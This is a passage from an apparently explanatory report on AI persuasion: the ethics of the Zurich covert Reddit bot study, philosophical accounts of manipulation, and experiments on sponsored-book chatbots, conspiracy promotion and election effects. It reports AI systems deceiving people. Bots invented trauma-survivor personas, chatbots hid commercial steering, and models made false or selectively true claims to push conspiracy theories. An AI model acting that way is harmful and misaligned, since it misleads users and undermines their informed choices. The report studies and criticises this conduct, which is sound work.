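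2. People who know they are in a study behave differently, so only a covert test shows what such AI can do.
3. The harm to each person is small.
4. The public gains knowledge that it can use to protect itself.

The Zurich team defended its study on four grounds. In posts that Ho quotes, it called earlier trials "highly artificial" and said that trials with consent can't reproduce how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them. According to Engadget, the team described its study as low-risk and argued that anyone could already use the same capabilities, for example to manipulate elections. It also told the moderators that the forum was an ethical place for the test because its users ask for arguments against their own views.

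The university agreed that the insights were important and the risks minimal, but independent scholars seem to have offered little support. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that research with high social value can justify deception, but also called consent a cornerstone of ethical research. iAfrica reports that Matt Hodgkinson, a member of the Committee on Publication Ethics speaking in a personal capacity, agreed that deception is sometimes justified but said that this "feels excessive".

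The premise about behavior has better academic support. Swissinfo cites Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, misinformation researchers in Ireland, who argue that some experiments need deception because people become suspicious when they know they may see something misleading. But they also say that researchers should tell people they are taking part in research and get explicit consent to use their data. On that view, researchers may present a study of fake news as a study of news habits, but they must still tell participants that they are in a study.

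Some critics would reject the argument even if all four premises were true. Peter Kirchschlaeger, an ethicist quoted in the University of Lucerne's *Tagesanzeiger* (2025), says researchers must inform people "comprehensively and clearly in advance" and guarantee voluntary participation. Taken literally, this would also rule out much ordinary psychology research, including trials that hide whether a partner is human. The Common Rule's position seems more reasonable, because it allows some deception but limits the risk researchers can impose on people who haven't agreed to it.

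### Does the threat justify the test?

Some of the people the experiment angered still accept that the threat is real. Logan MacGregor, a moderator of the forum, told Ho that the researchers were right about the challenges of AI and probably meant well, but had gone about it the wrong way.

The threat is a good reason to study AI persuasion, but a covert study still does harm, because adding hidden bots to a forum that already has them makes the forum worse. The threat also makes the results harder to interpret. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, points out that Reddit has so much AI-generated content that the bots may have been persuading other language models.

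It is also unclear how the results would have helped anyone protect themselves, since the experiment did not test warnings, labels or ways to spot a bot. Its most useful finding for defenders was that Reddit had blocked most of the experiment's accounts, and the team could have learned that by testing Reddit's detection systems with the company's permission.

### What a covert test can measure

Knowing that they are in a study probably affects how people respond, but the Zurich experiment could not measure the difference. That would require two groups facing the same AI, one aware of the study and one unaware, and all of the Zurich team's subjects were unaware. The consented trials cannot serve as the aware group because they measured shifts on a 100-point scale, while the Zurich experiment counted deltas.

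Posters on r/ChangeMyView were also less unsuspecting than the team's argument requires. They had asked strangers to try to change their minds, though they didn't know that some of the strangers were bots. The team used this request to defend the ethics of the setting, but it weakens their claim that the setting was realistic, because election propaganda is aimed at people who haven't asked anyone to challenge them.

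Whether the research was practicable without a waiver depends on the wording of its question. Trials with consent can show whether AI is more persuasive than people, but only a covert test can show how often undisclosed bots earn deltas from users of one forum. Researchers can nearly always make a question narrow enough to require deception, so a review board should also ask whether the narrow question is worth answering. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the project's scientific quality was "more than dubious" and that "bad science is bad ethics". A study that can't answer its question has no benefit to weigh against its risks, and this one lacked even a control group of posts without bot comments.

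### Harm to the people in the threads

The experiment itself probably did little harm to most posters, who had asked for counterarguments and received them. But the risk to the most vulnerable posters matters more than the risk to the average one, and researchers on an anonymous forum have no reliable way to screen out children or people in crisis.

The bot that claimed to have survived statutory rape is the clearest example. 404 Media reproduces its comment, which appeared under a post about sexual violence against men. The bot wrote that it was "not especially traumatized" and that women are victimized more often and suffer more. A male survivor reading the thread would have thought another male survivor had written this. Hurst says people could have felt humiliated or had painful memories triggered. She thinks the bot that posed as a trauma therapist probably disqualified the study from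 the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life.

A defender could answer that strangers on Reddit often tell such stories, some of them false, so reading one is an ordinary risk of using the site. This argument has some merit for the milder inventions. But the comparison with daily life is meant to limit the risks researchers add, and it would protect nobody if researchers could imitate the worst behavior they found online.

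Nobody knows how much distress the comments caused. The researchers checked the text of the comments, but they could not see who was reading. People who don't know they are in a study can't report harm to the researchers or withdraw. When the university said the risks were minimal, it was therefore judging what was likely, not reporting a finding.

### Profiling

Everyone could see the bots' comments but not the profiles that the software compiled. The moderators, quoted by 9to5Mac, objected that the AI had targeted posters "in personal ways that they did not sign up for".

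The researchers could reply that they used only public posts. Under the Common Rule, information is private if people can reasonably expect that nobody is recording it or that it will not become public, so Reddit posts would often not count as private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* describes two objections to this reasoning. The first is that privacy depends on context, including what users expect and what harm can follow when information leaves the place where they shared it. The second is that AI can infer sensitive facts from harmless ones. For example, if a user mentions a college course in one forum and a rent increase in another, a model could guess their age and political affiliation even though they never revealed either.

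The team also did not need to profile users for most of what it wanted to know. It could have compared AI with human commenters using only the generic arm, which required nothing but the post. The profiles served only to test personalization, and the experiment was too small to do that well. The prompt falsely stated that users had consented, which makes the profiling even harder to defend.

### A community's rules and its trust

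Sprumont objected both to the deception and to the deliberate breach of rules on which a community had built its trust. The moderators would have refused permission, and the researchers could argue that volunteers on one forum should not be able to veto research that matters to everyone.

Breaking a site's rules can be defensible when the site is the subject of the investigation. If researchers suspect a housing website of discrimination, for example, asking the company's permission to create test accounts would alert it to the test. But r/ChangeMyView was not under suspicion. Its ban on bots protected the people the researchers were experimenting on, and the researchers broke the ban because they expected the forum to refuse permission.

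Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked in a post quoted by Retraction Watch whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't engaging with bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, said the discussion on Reddit showed the study had already caused harm.

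Much of that harm came from the announcement. If the researchers had kept quiet, users would have gone on trusting the forum. One reader commented under Retraction Watch's report that this trust was already misplaced. But ethical rules require researchers to tell people afterward, so loss of trust is a foreseeable harm of any covert study done properly, and the researchers should have taken it into account from the start.

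Telling people afterward is also harder on a forum than in a laboratory. Posters may have deleted their accounts, and researchers have no list of the people who only read the threads. Someone who changed their mind because of an invented story needs to know which story was invented, so a general announcement isn't enough. The moderators published account names, but Engadget reports that many of the comments had since disappeared and readers had to look for them in an archive made by 404 Media. In *The Ethics of Consent*, Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer (2025) list debriefing after large experiments and bots posing as participants among the problems researchers in their field have been examining.

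### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The obvious precedent is an experiment, made public in 2014, in which Facebook altered users' news feeds to test whether positive or negative posts by friends affected the users' moods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it involved nearly 690,000 users, none of whom gave informed consent.

The first defense was that users had accepted Facebook's terms of service. These ran to more than 9,000 words and mentioned "research" only in passing, in the data use policy. It then emerged that the version in force during the experiment had not mentioned research at all. Even a clear mention would have been weak evidence of consent, since agreeing to use a website is different from agreeing to take part in an experiment.

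Facebook's study involved hundreds of times as many people as the Zurich experiment but deceived each of them less. The posts were real and came from users' own friends, whereas the Zurich comments included an invented rape and an invented family immigration history. Feeds also vary from day to day anyway, so Facebook could more plausibly claim minimal risk. But with so many people, even rare harms add up. If the change had seriously affected one user in 10,000, that would have been 69 people whom Facebook could not have identified.

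Facebook later admitted that it had conducted the study the wrong way, and it set up an internal ethics review with staff training and research checkpoints. The scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann objected that this changed the process but revealed little about the values behind the company's decisions. A later study of ethics staff at Silicon Valley companies found considerable tension between their work and the companies' business models. The encyclopedia notes that companies still seldom put internal research through formal ethical review unless they are working with academics. They also rarely publish this research, so the public may know less about such experiments than it did in 2014.

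### Four alternatives

Researchers can withhold a great deal from people who have consented to a trial. Persuadees in the 2026 contests and the quiz experiment knew they were in a study but not whether their partner was human. Both designs also used random assignment, which the Zurich comparison with humans lacked. But participants in such trials can't scroll past a message as people can online, and the trials can't reproduce the experience of arguing in front of a community one cares about.

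Researchers can keep some of the benefit of testing people without their knowledge by asking for consent well before the test. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report suggests applying an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok, that people can approve a type of secret without knowing its details. Members of a forum could agree that some replies to their posts in the next six months may come from an AI. They would probably become less suspicious as the weeks passed, and researchers could vary the delay to measure how much suspicion matters. The main drawback is that people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

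OpenAI, which has an agreement to train its models on Reddit content, tested their persuasiveness with archived threads from r/ChangeMyView. The forum's moderators described this as the more ethical design because OpenAI used a downloaded copy rather than experimenting on people without their consent. Pursuit also cites OpenAI's work to dispute the Zurich team's claim that its study was unprecedented.

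Testing on archived threads avoids exposing posters to bots, but the original poster, whose view the new reply is meant to change, can't read it or award it a delta. Somebody else has to judge how persuasive it is, and such ratings are a poor substitute for changed minds. A model trained on Reddit may also have seen the thread before, including the argument that won. Archived tests still raise a consent question, because the posters never agreed to this use of their words. But they don't add lies to a live conversation, which was the worst part of the Zurich design.

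A third option is to work with moderators. According to 404 Media, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView have helped more than a dozen research teams whose work later appeared in peer-reviewed journals. But one moderator objected, in comments to Retraction Watch, that the Zurich team had not asked permission and had manipulated members instead of observing them. The moderators were therefore unlikely to allow hidden bots, whatever the safeguards. Researchers might need to find a more willing community or build one, and a new forum would struggle to attract people who care about the arguments.

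Some critics do not oppose experiments on real platforms. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias say in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there is "no question" that the Zurich experiment was unethical, but as their title suggests, they want such research to continue ethically and transparently.

Finally, researchers can replace people with simulated users. This carries no risk to posters and costs little, so it is a good way to screen out harmful prompts before a trial, but it estimates persuasion poorly. When OpenAI's o3 had to discover its partner's preferences in the persuasion game described earlier, it did far worse against a bot than against people playing the same role. A simulation can overestimate or underestimate persuasion, and only a test on people would show which.

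Trials with consent are the best way to test whether AI argues better than humans. Delayed tests on volunteers are the most promising way to study real forums, but surprisingly, nobody seems to have run a large one.

### Publishing and citing the results

The moderators wanted the university to block publication because they feared it would encourage other researchers to test people without their knowledge. Their concern is reasonable, since publications bring academics jobs and grants, and a journal that accepts such a paper rewards the breach. The university replied that the results were important enough to make suppressing them disproportionate.

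The paper's claims have continued to circulate since its withdrawal. About four months later, Horizons introduced its interview with Hurst by repeating that the AI had been three to six times more successful than humans. The public has a striking number but no data to check it against, which may be worse than either full publication or silence.

It would be better to release the results without rewarding the researchers. They could give up the journal article and let independent statisticians publish a summary that gives the number of deltas in each arm, includes deleted posts, and leaves out personal profiles. Users should first have a chance to remove their data, as Hurst recommends. PNAS instead added an expression of concern about consent to the Facebook study it had published and left the paper in place, so other researchers can still read and criticize it.

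Citing the Zurich draft is defensible if the writer explains how the team got the results and how weak they are. Leaving it out would leave its boldest claims unanswered. But it isn't needed to show that AI can be more persuasive than people, because later trials whose participants consented provide much stronger evidence. Deciding whether to cite a covert study would be harder if it had found something that could save lives and that no ethical study could confirm. Even then, ignoring the finding would mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong, and it would make more sense to penalize the researchers.

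### Whether committees should be able to say no

Zurich's ethics committee could only advise. A review board under the Common Rule can reject a study, demand changes, or suspend approval if the researchers break its requirements. University officials can overrule the board's approval but not its refusal. Researchers also have to report any planned change and wait for permission, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate danger. If these rules had applied in Zurich, the researchers would have needed the board's permission to switch from arguments based on values to personalized ones.

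Committees make mistakes, and a cautious one can block useful work. Binding review may also push experiments into companies that don't need anyone's approval. But advice that researchers may ignore gives the least protection when they most want to go ahead. The committee had identified the main problems with the Reddit study months before it began, and its warning made no difference.

A veto would not have solved everything. The university says that the lead researcher had left before the experiment started, and a committee has little power over someone who no longer works there. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen a bot posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. A reviewer who read the prompts could have foreseen this, because the prompts allowed the model to invent a persona with a personal history. Committees should ask for the prompts and sample output before approving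 studies like this one. They could also follow UKRI's advice to bring in an independent expert when a proposal is novel, and a forum moderator would be a sensible choice.

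## When persuasion by AI becomes manipulation

An AI can change someone's mind fairly or unfairly, and the attitude shift looks the same either way. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) offers workable definitions. Persuasion is influence that works through people's thinking and that they could in principle resist. It is rational when the persuader openly offers reasons, evidence and sound argument, and manipulative when the persuader covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Deception is manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. Coercion relies on pressure so strong that no reasonable person would be expected to refuse, so it does not count as persuasion.

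Philosophers disagree about nearly every part of the definition of manipulation, and these disagreements lead to different verdicts on whether the same AI is manipulative.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, says the dominant view is that manipulators bypass or subvert people's capacity to reason. Subliminal advertising would bypass that capacity completely if it worked as well as people imagine. Subverting is a looser idea. For example, officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law leave people able to reason but make them reason badly.

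*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) treats manipulation as leading someone astray. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, people should attend to what is relevant, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal. This is often called the trickery account, but it doesn't require lying. A manipulator can point to true but irrelevant facts, or supply so many that the person can't concentrate on the relevant ones.

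A third account defines manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) credits an especially influential version to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who count influence as hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are obvious to the target.

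Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators don't choose their methods for how well those methods reveal good reasons, though they need not want anyone to make a mistake. In one of his examples, a politician gives sound arguments for protecting the environment, but only because voters care about it. In a similar example from Gorin, someone gives a friend honest advice for two months to build trust for a planned lie. Both examples imply that a persuader can manipulate people with good arguments.

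### The accounts applied to four cases

| Case | Bypassing or subverting reason | Trickery | Hidden influence | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged debate with a visible machine | No | No, unless its points are knowingly misleading | No | Debatable |
| Stream of mostly true claims | Usually not | If the claims distract or mislead | Partly | Yes, if the AI picks claims only for their effect |
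| Confident push toward a wrong answer | Subverts | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Invented trauma survivor | Subverts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Project Debater's audience knew that it was a machine, which side it was on, and that an opponent would reply. Its arguments might count as manipulation only under the negligence account, since the system would argue for whichever side it was given. But by that standard, every competitive debater would be a manipulator. It is more sensible to see debate as a format for presenting reasons to an audience, where everyone present knows the debaters didn't choose their sides.

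The accounts differ most on the stream of mostly true claims. A chatbot that lists facts about the state pension gives people something to reason about, and they can see which side it is on but not what it left out. On Noggle's account, whether this is manipulation depends on whether the facts are relevant and give a fair impression. Klenk's account counts more strongly against the *Science* study's method of sending the draft most likely to persuade, because that method selects a good argument only if it is also the most persuasive.

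In the quiz, Claude's false claim about Darwin's ship was plainly trickery. Whether the trickery was hidden is less clear, because quiz takers knew their partner might not be helpful but didn't know on which questions. The honest half of the quiz is harder to classify. A good track record makes an AI more persuasive, so truthful answers can make a later lie more convincing, as in Gorin's example.

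The bot that posed as a survivor of statutory rape is manipulative on any reasonable account, but a strict account of manipulation as bypassing reason would not count it, because readers who gave weight to a survivor's testimony were reasoning sensibly from a false premise. Gorin makes the same point with a candidate who quotes Scripture he doesn't believe so that religious voters will think he is like them. The trick works only because the voters can draw the inference he wants.

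Noggle's account is also hard to apply to AI, because it says manipulation requires an attempt to lead someone astray, and researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions. Jones and Bergen suggest looking instead at whether the behavior came from examples in the training data, rewards during training, or instructions. In nearly all the contests it came at least partly from instructions, so people with intentions were behind it.

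### Which contests measured manipulation

Most of the contests measured only persuasion. Jones and Bergen note that people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational and manipulative methods, and an attitude shift doesn't show which kind worked. The main exception is the half of the quiz where persuaders argued for wrong answers, since any success there came from misleading people. The Zurich experiment used manipulation but couldn't isolate its effect.

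One way to test for manipulation is to reveal the method to the person and see whether their change of mind lasts. Someone persuaded by good reasons should still endorse their new view, while someone who was manipulated will tend to feel "played", as Jones and Bergen put it. Two sets of experiments on AI persuasion published in 2026, one on shopping and one on conspiracy theories, came close to this test. Neither included human persuaders, so they don't show whether AI is better at manipulation than humans are.

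### A chatbot with something to sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The software had secretly and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All participants had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception.

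| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy column shows what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most of the failures were people who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of people noticed any in the chatbot that was told to persuade, but those who did were usually right about which books it favored.

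The chatbot rarely invented facts. It praised sponsored books highly and described the others flatly and with caveats. Adding caveats was the technique most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book, although the researchers didn't randomize the techniques. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so there was no reason based on quality to favor them as a group. This uneven treatment is close to Noggle's idea of misdirected attention.

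When a chatbot promoting sponsored books was told to hide its persuasion, its success rate fell by about 20 points, mainly because it treated the other books less unfairly. It still got people to choose sponsored books at about twice the rate expected by chance.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead, and about a third kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, 3.2 in the neutral chat, and an insignificant 1.2 in the search condition. Salvi and colleagues take these small drops as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people. That reading is too generous, because participants could only exchange their book for a dollar, not for a different book. Letting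 them return to the catalog would have shown more clearly whether they still endorsed their choice.

### What labels do

Telling people they are dealing with an AI seems to offer little protection. Matz and colleagues' personality-matched ads kept most of their appeal despite the disclosure, and Tomaino's results suggest that a label could even help the persuader.

An AI label also leaves out whose interests the AI serves, which is the most useful information. Everyone who used the shopping chatbot knew it was a chatbot. The "Sponsored" label did reveal the commercial interest, but the share of users choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

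Such labels may still be useful, since the published standard errors imply a plausible range from a drop of about 12 points in the sponsored books' share to a rise of 1. The labeled and unlabeled versions also ran about two weeks apart, with separately recruited participants, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment. But even a drop of 12 points would leave sponsored books with more than twice the share expected by chance.

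The result suggests that disclosure remedies hidden influence but not trickery. A buyer who sees a label learns that the chatbot has a motive, but still doesn't learn the good points about the other books that the chatbot left out.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

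The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the fourth used four newer models. The researchers allowed the AI to lie whichever side it was on, except in the third experiment.

| Model | Belief change when arguing for the theory | Belief change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
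| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

With the standard GPT-4o, arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on average, but it produced more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their conspiracy theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

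The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for them, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Standard GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, had tried to persuade people in 97% of such conversations. Safeguards can therefore work, but the other three models show that new models don't necessarily have them.

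Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its success at promoting conspiracies by roughly two-thirds and hardly affected its success at debunking them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to argue for it and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, so these failures explain only part of the drop.

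The remaining effect matters for defining manipulation because it is the clearest evidence that mostly true claims can be manipulative, as Noggle's account allows. The model was using mostly true statements to support theories that were nearly all false, a practice known as paltering. Fact-checkers would find little to correct, because the deception lies in what the model selects and implies.

A second AI conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, at least right away. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The researchers had an ethical duty to correct people immediately, so they couldn't find out how long the false beliefs would have lasted if, as with a real manipulator, no correction had followed.

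People were also more careful about what they would post publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Talking to a debunking AI lowered the share who would post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Claude and Grok, arguing for the theories, each raised it by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. The posts were hypothetical, but Costello and colleagues plausibly suggest that people worry about their reputation when they share a doubtful claim.

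### Persuasion that nobody asked for

All these systems had instructions to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion*, an audit from April 2026, looked for persuasive techniques in answers to ordinary requests for advice or information. The researchers took 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and had language models play both the user and the assistant in 6,000 conversations. For comparison, some of the assistants had instructions to persuade.

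Without such instructions, five models replying to Reddit posts used at least one of the 40 techniques on the researchers' list in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Of 372 popular human replies to the same posts, 63.4% used at least one. The models' most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of their replies and 22.6% of the human ones. People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony, and only people made threats.

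The figure of nearly 100% is less alarming than it sounds, because most of what the audit found would count as rational persuasion under Jones and Bergen's definitions. Its list of techniques includes giving logical reasons, citing evidence and offering encouragement, which are hard to avoid in a helpful answer. Longer replies also have more room for techniques. No real users took part, so the audit doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

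When the researchers told the models to persuade, only 3.7% of replies prompted users to reflect on the question, about 18 percentage points lower than without that instruction. In conversations about mental health, uninstructed models offered encouragement in 53.1% of replies. The researchers worry that this could validate harmful beliefs. If it did, it could count as manipulation on Klenk's account, even though nobody meant to mislead the user.

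### The law and the companies' own rules

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal techniques, which correspond to bypassing reason, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, which are closer to trickery. The ban applies if a technique aims to materially distort behavior or has that effect. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

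The harm requirement excludes many cases. A chatbot that steers someone toward a $7 book would almost certainly be legal under Article 5, but one that used the same methods to sell a ruinous investment might not be. Promoting a conspiracy theory is harder to judge, because the harm from one person's changed belief may be small or impossible to trace. A separate rule in the Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, but this would not have helped the book buyers, who already knew.

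OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework listed persuasion among the dangerous capabilities to measure before releasing a model. The April 2025 version removed it and left the risk to other measures, such as rules for model behavior, a ban on using the models for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm.

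Google DeepMind's approach has the advantage that the company must look for the capability in advance, while rules on use depend on catching people who break them. But a framework is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. In the conspiracy experiments, the model that mostly refused to mislead people was OpenAI's, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88% of conversations.

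## Whether the results carry over to elections and online life

A chatbot can shift the people it talks to by several points and still leave the electorate almost unchanged, because most voters never talk to it and those who do tend to drift back. The average shift across a population is a product of four numbers:

average shift = share reached × share who stay to talk × shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts

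In trials with paid participants, the first two numbers are 100%. The table compares such a trial with two invented cases. All three assume a 3-point shift on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference, a third of which remains after a month. Trials during recent elections found roughly this. In the first invented case, a campaign texts half of all voters, and 1.7% of them get into a conversation. In the second, 40% of voters use the same popular chatbot, half of those discuss the election with it, and its maker has set it to favor one candidate.

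| Case | Reached | Stay to talk | Average shift at first | Average shift after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid trial | 100% | 100% | 3 points | 1 point |
| Campaign texts | 50% | 1.7% | 0.026 points | 0.009 points |
| Slanted popular chatbot | 40% | 50% | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

The texting campaign has less than a hundredth of the trial's effect, and better arguments could not make up for that. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues more generally that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The AI that beat the champion debaters was about one and a half times as persuasive as they were, so a debater who reached twice as many people would have changed more minds than the AI.

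### Trials during three election campaigns

The assumptions about size and duration come from experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. In the US experiment, 2,306 citizens rated their support for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored one candidate. Participants knew it was an AI. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, pro-Trump chatbots that focused on policy moved Harris supporters 2.3 points toward Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that pro-Harris chatbots moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris.

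Scientific American reports that similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants, had stronger results. The effect was also larger, at more than 10 points, in a trial about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The pattern suggests that AI moves people least on the choices they have thought about most, which would make a presidential election between two famous candidates one of the hardest cases.

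*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study, calls the effects striking because political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But a one-point shift on a scale of support is a smaller effect than a one-percentage-point shift in votes, since someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 still votes for Trump. Science News reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. It quotes the political scientist Lisa Argyle as saying that the chatbots change how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate, but not how they view their own candidate.

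In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, two computer scientists drew opposite conclusions about the results. Daniel Gayo Avello pointed out that participants had volunteered and that nobody measured actual votes. Walter Quattrociocchi thought the results probably understate AI's influence, because people outside a study encounter AI repeatedly. Both could be right, since volunteering inflates the estimate of how many people will talk to a chatbot, and a single short conversation can't show the effect of repeated ones.

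### What was left after ten months

The longest follow-up so far comes from the contests with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to answer the same questions again, and 2,782 persuadees from the three studies of political attitudes did so, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), so the AI was ahead by only 1.5 points.

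Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a shift lasting for months can't just be people telling researchers what they want to hear. That is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted, but some of the 11 points that disappeared could still have come from people being polite to the researchers.

In the fundraising study, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave to Save the Children. But the charity kept the original donations, and a vote also stands once it is cast, so an effect that fades within weeks can still decide an action that people take only once.

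Most of the fading seems to happen early. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, which compared Claude with a video of a teacher, 57% of the chatbot's effect and 56% of the video's remained after five weeks. If the chatbot's effect kept fading at that rate, less than 1% of it would remain after ten months. In the expert contests, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after that time. This comparison is rough because the issues and countries were different.

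A campaign can also choose when to reach voters. The effect of a conversation on the eve of an election only has to last a day, although other campaigns are also competing for voters' attention then, which raises advertising prices.

### The price of a conversation

In political science, a standard model of persuasion has two steps: a voter first has to receive a message and then accept it. Chen and colleagues' 2025 study is unusual because it put a price on the first step. The team tried three ways of getting Americans to talk to a chatbot and compared the costs with those of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip:

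| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect after a month | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, through ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper than the video only because the researchers adjusted the two effects differently. In the experiment, the video and the chatbot each raised support for the immigration policy by about 5 points, measured a month later. The researchers then asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used the 1% for the video and did not discount the chatbot's effect.

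With the median answer, the YouTube ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Even if newer chatbots are one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video, as Chen and colleagues found on immigration in their later benchmark, they would still cost $32 or more per persuaded voter. Someone who types replies is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so the chatbot's estimated effect should be reduced less than the ad's, but it should still be reduced. The researchers acknowledge this, noting that people who came from Meta were less willing to engage than survey participants. The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result, because the experiment measured support for a policy and the calculation counts each new supporter as a vote.

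The estimates of scale are more reliable than the prices. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to produce 5,500 persuaded voters. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots were not yet a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but that this could change if it became easier to get people to talk to them.

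### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Early attempts to use AI for campaign calls went badly. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* describes how, in 2024, an Ohio congressional candidate's AI volunteer made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, and nearly everyone hung up within seconds.

By 2026, several firms were selling AI conversations by text message. According to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One firm, Convos, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its goal of 100 by July 2026.

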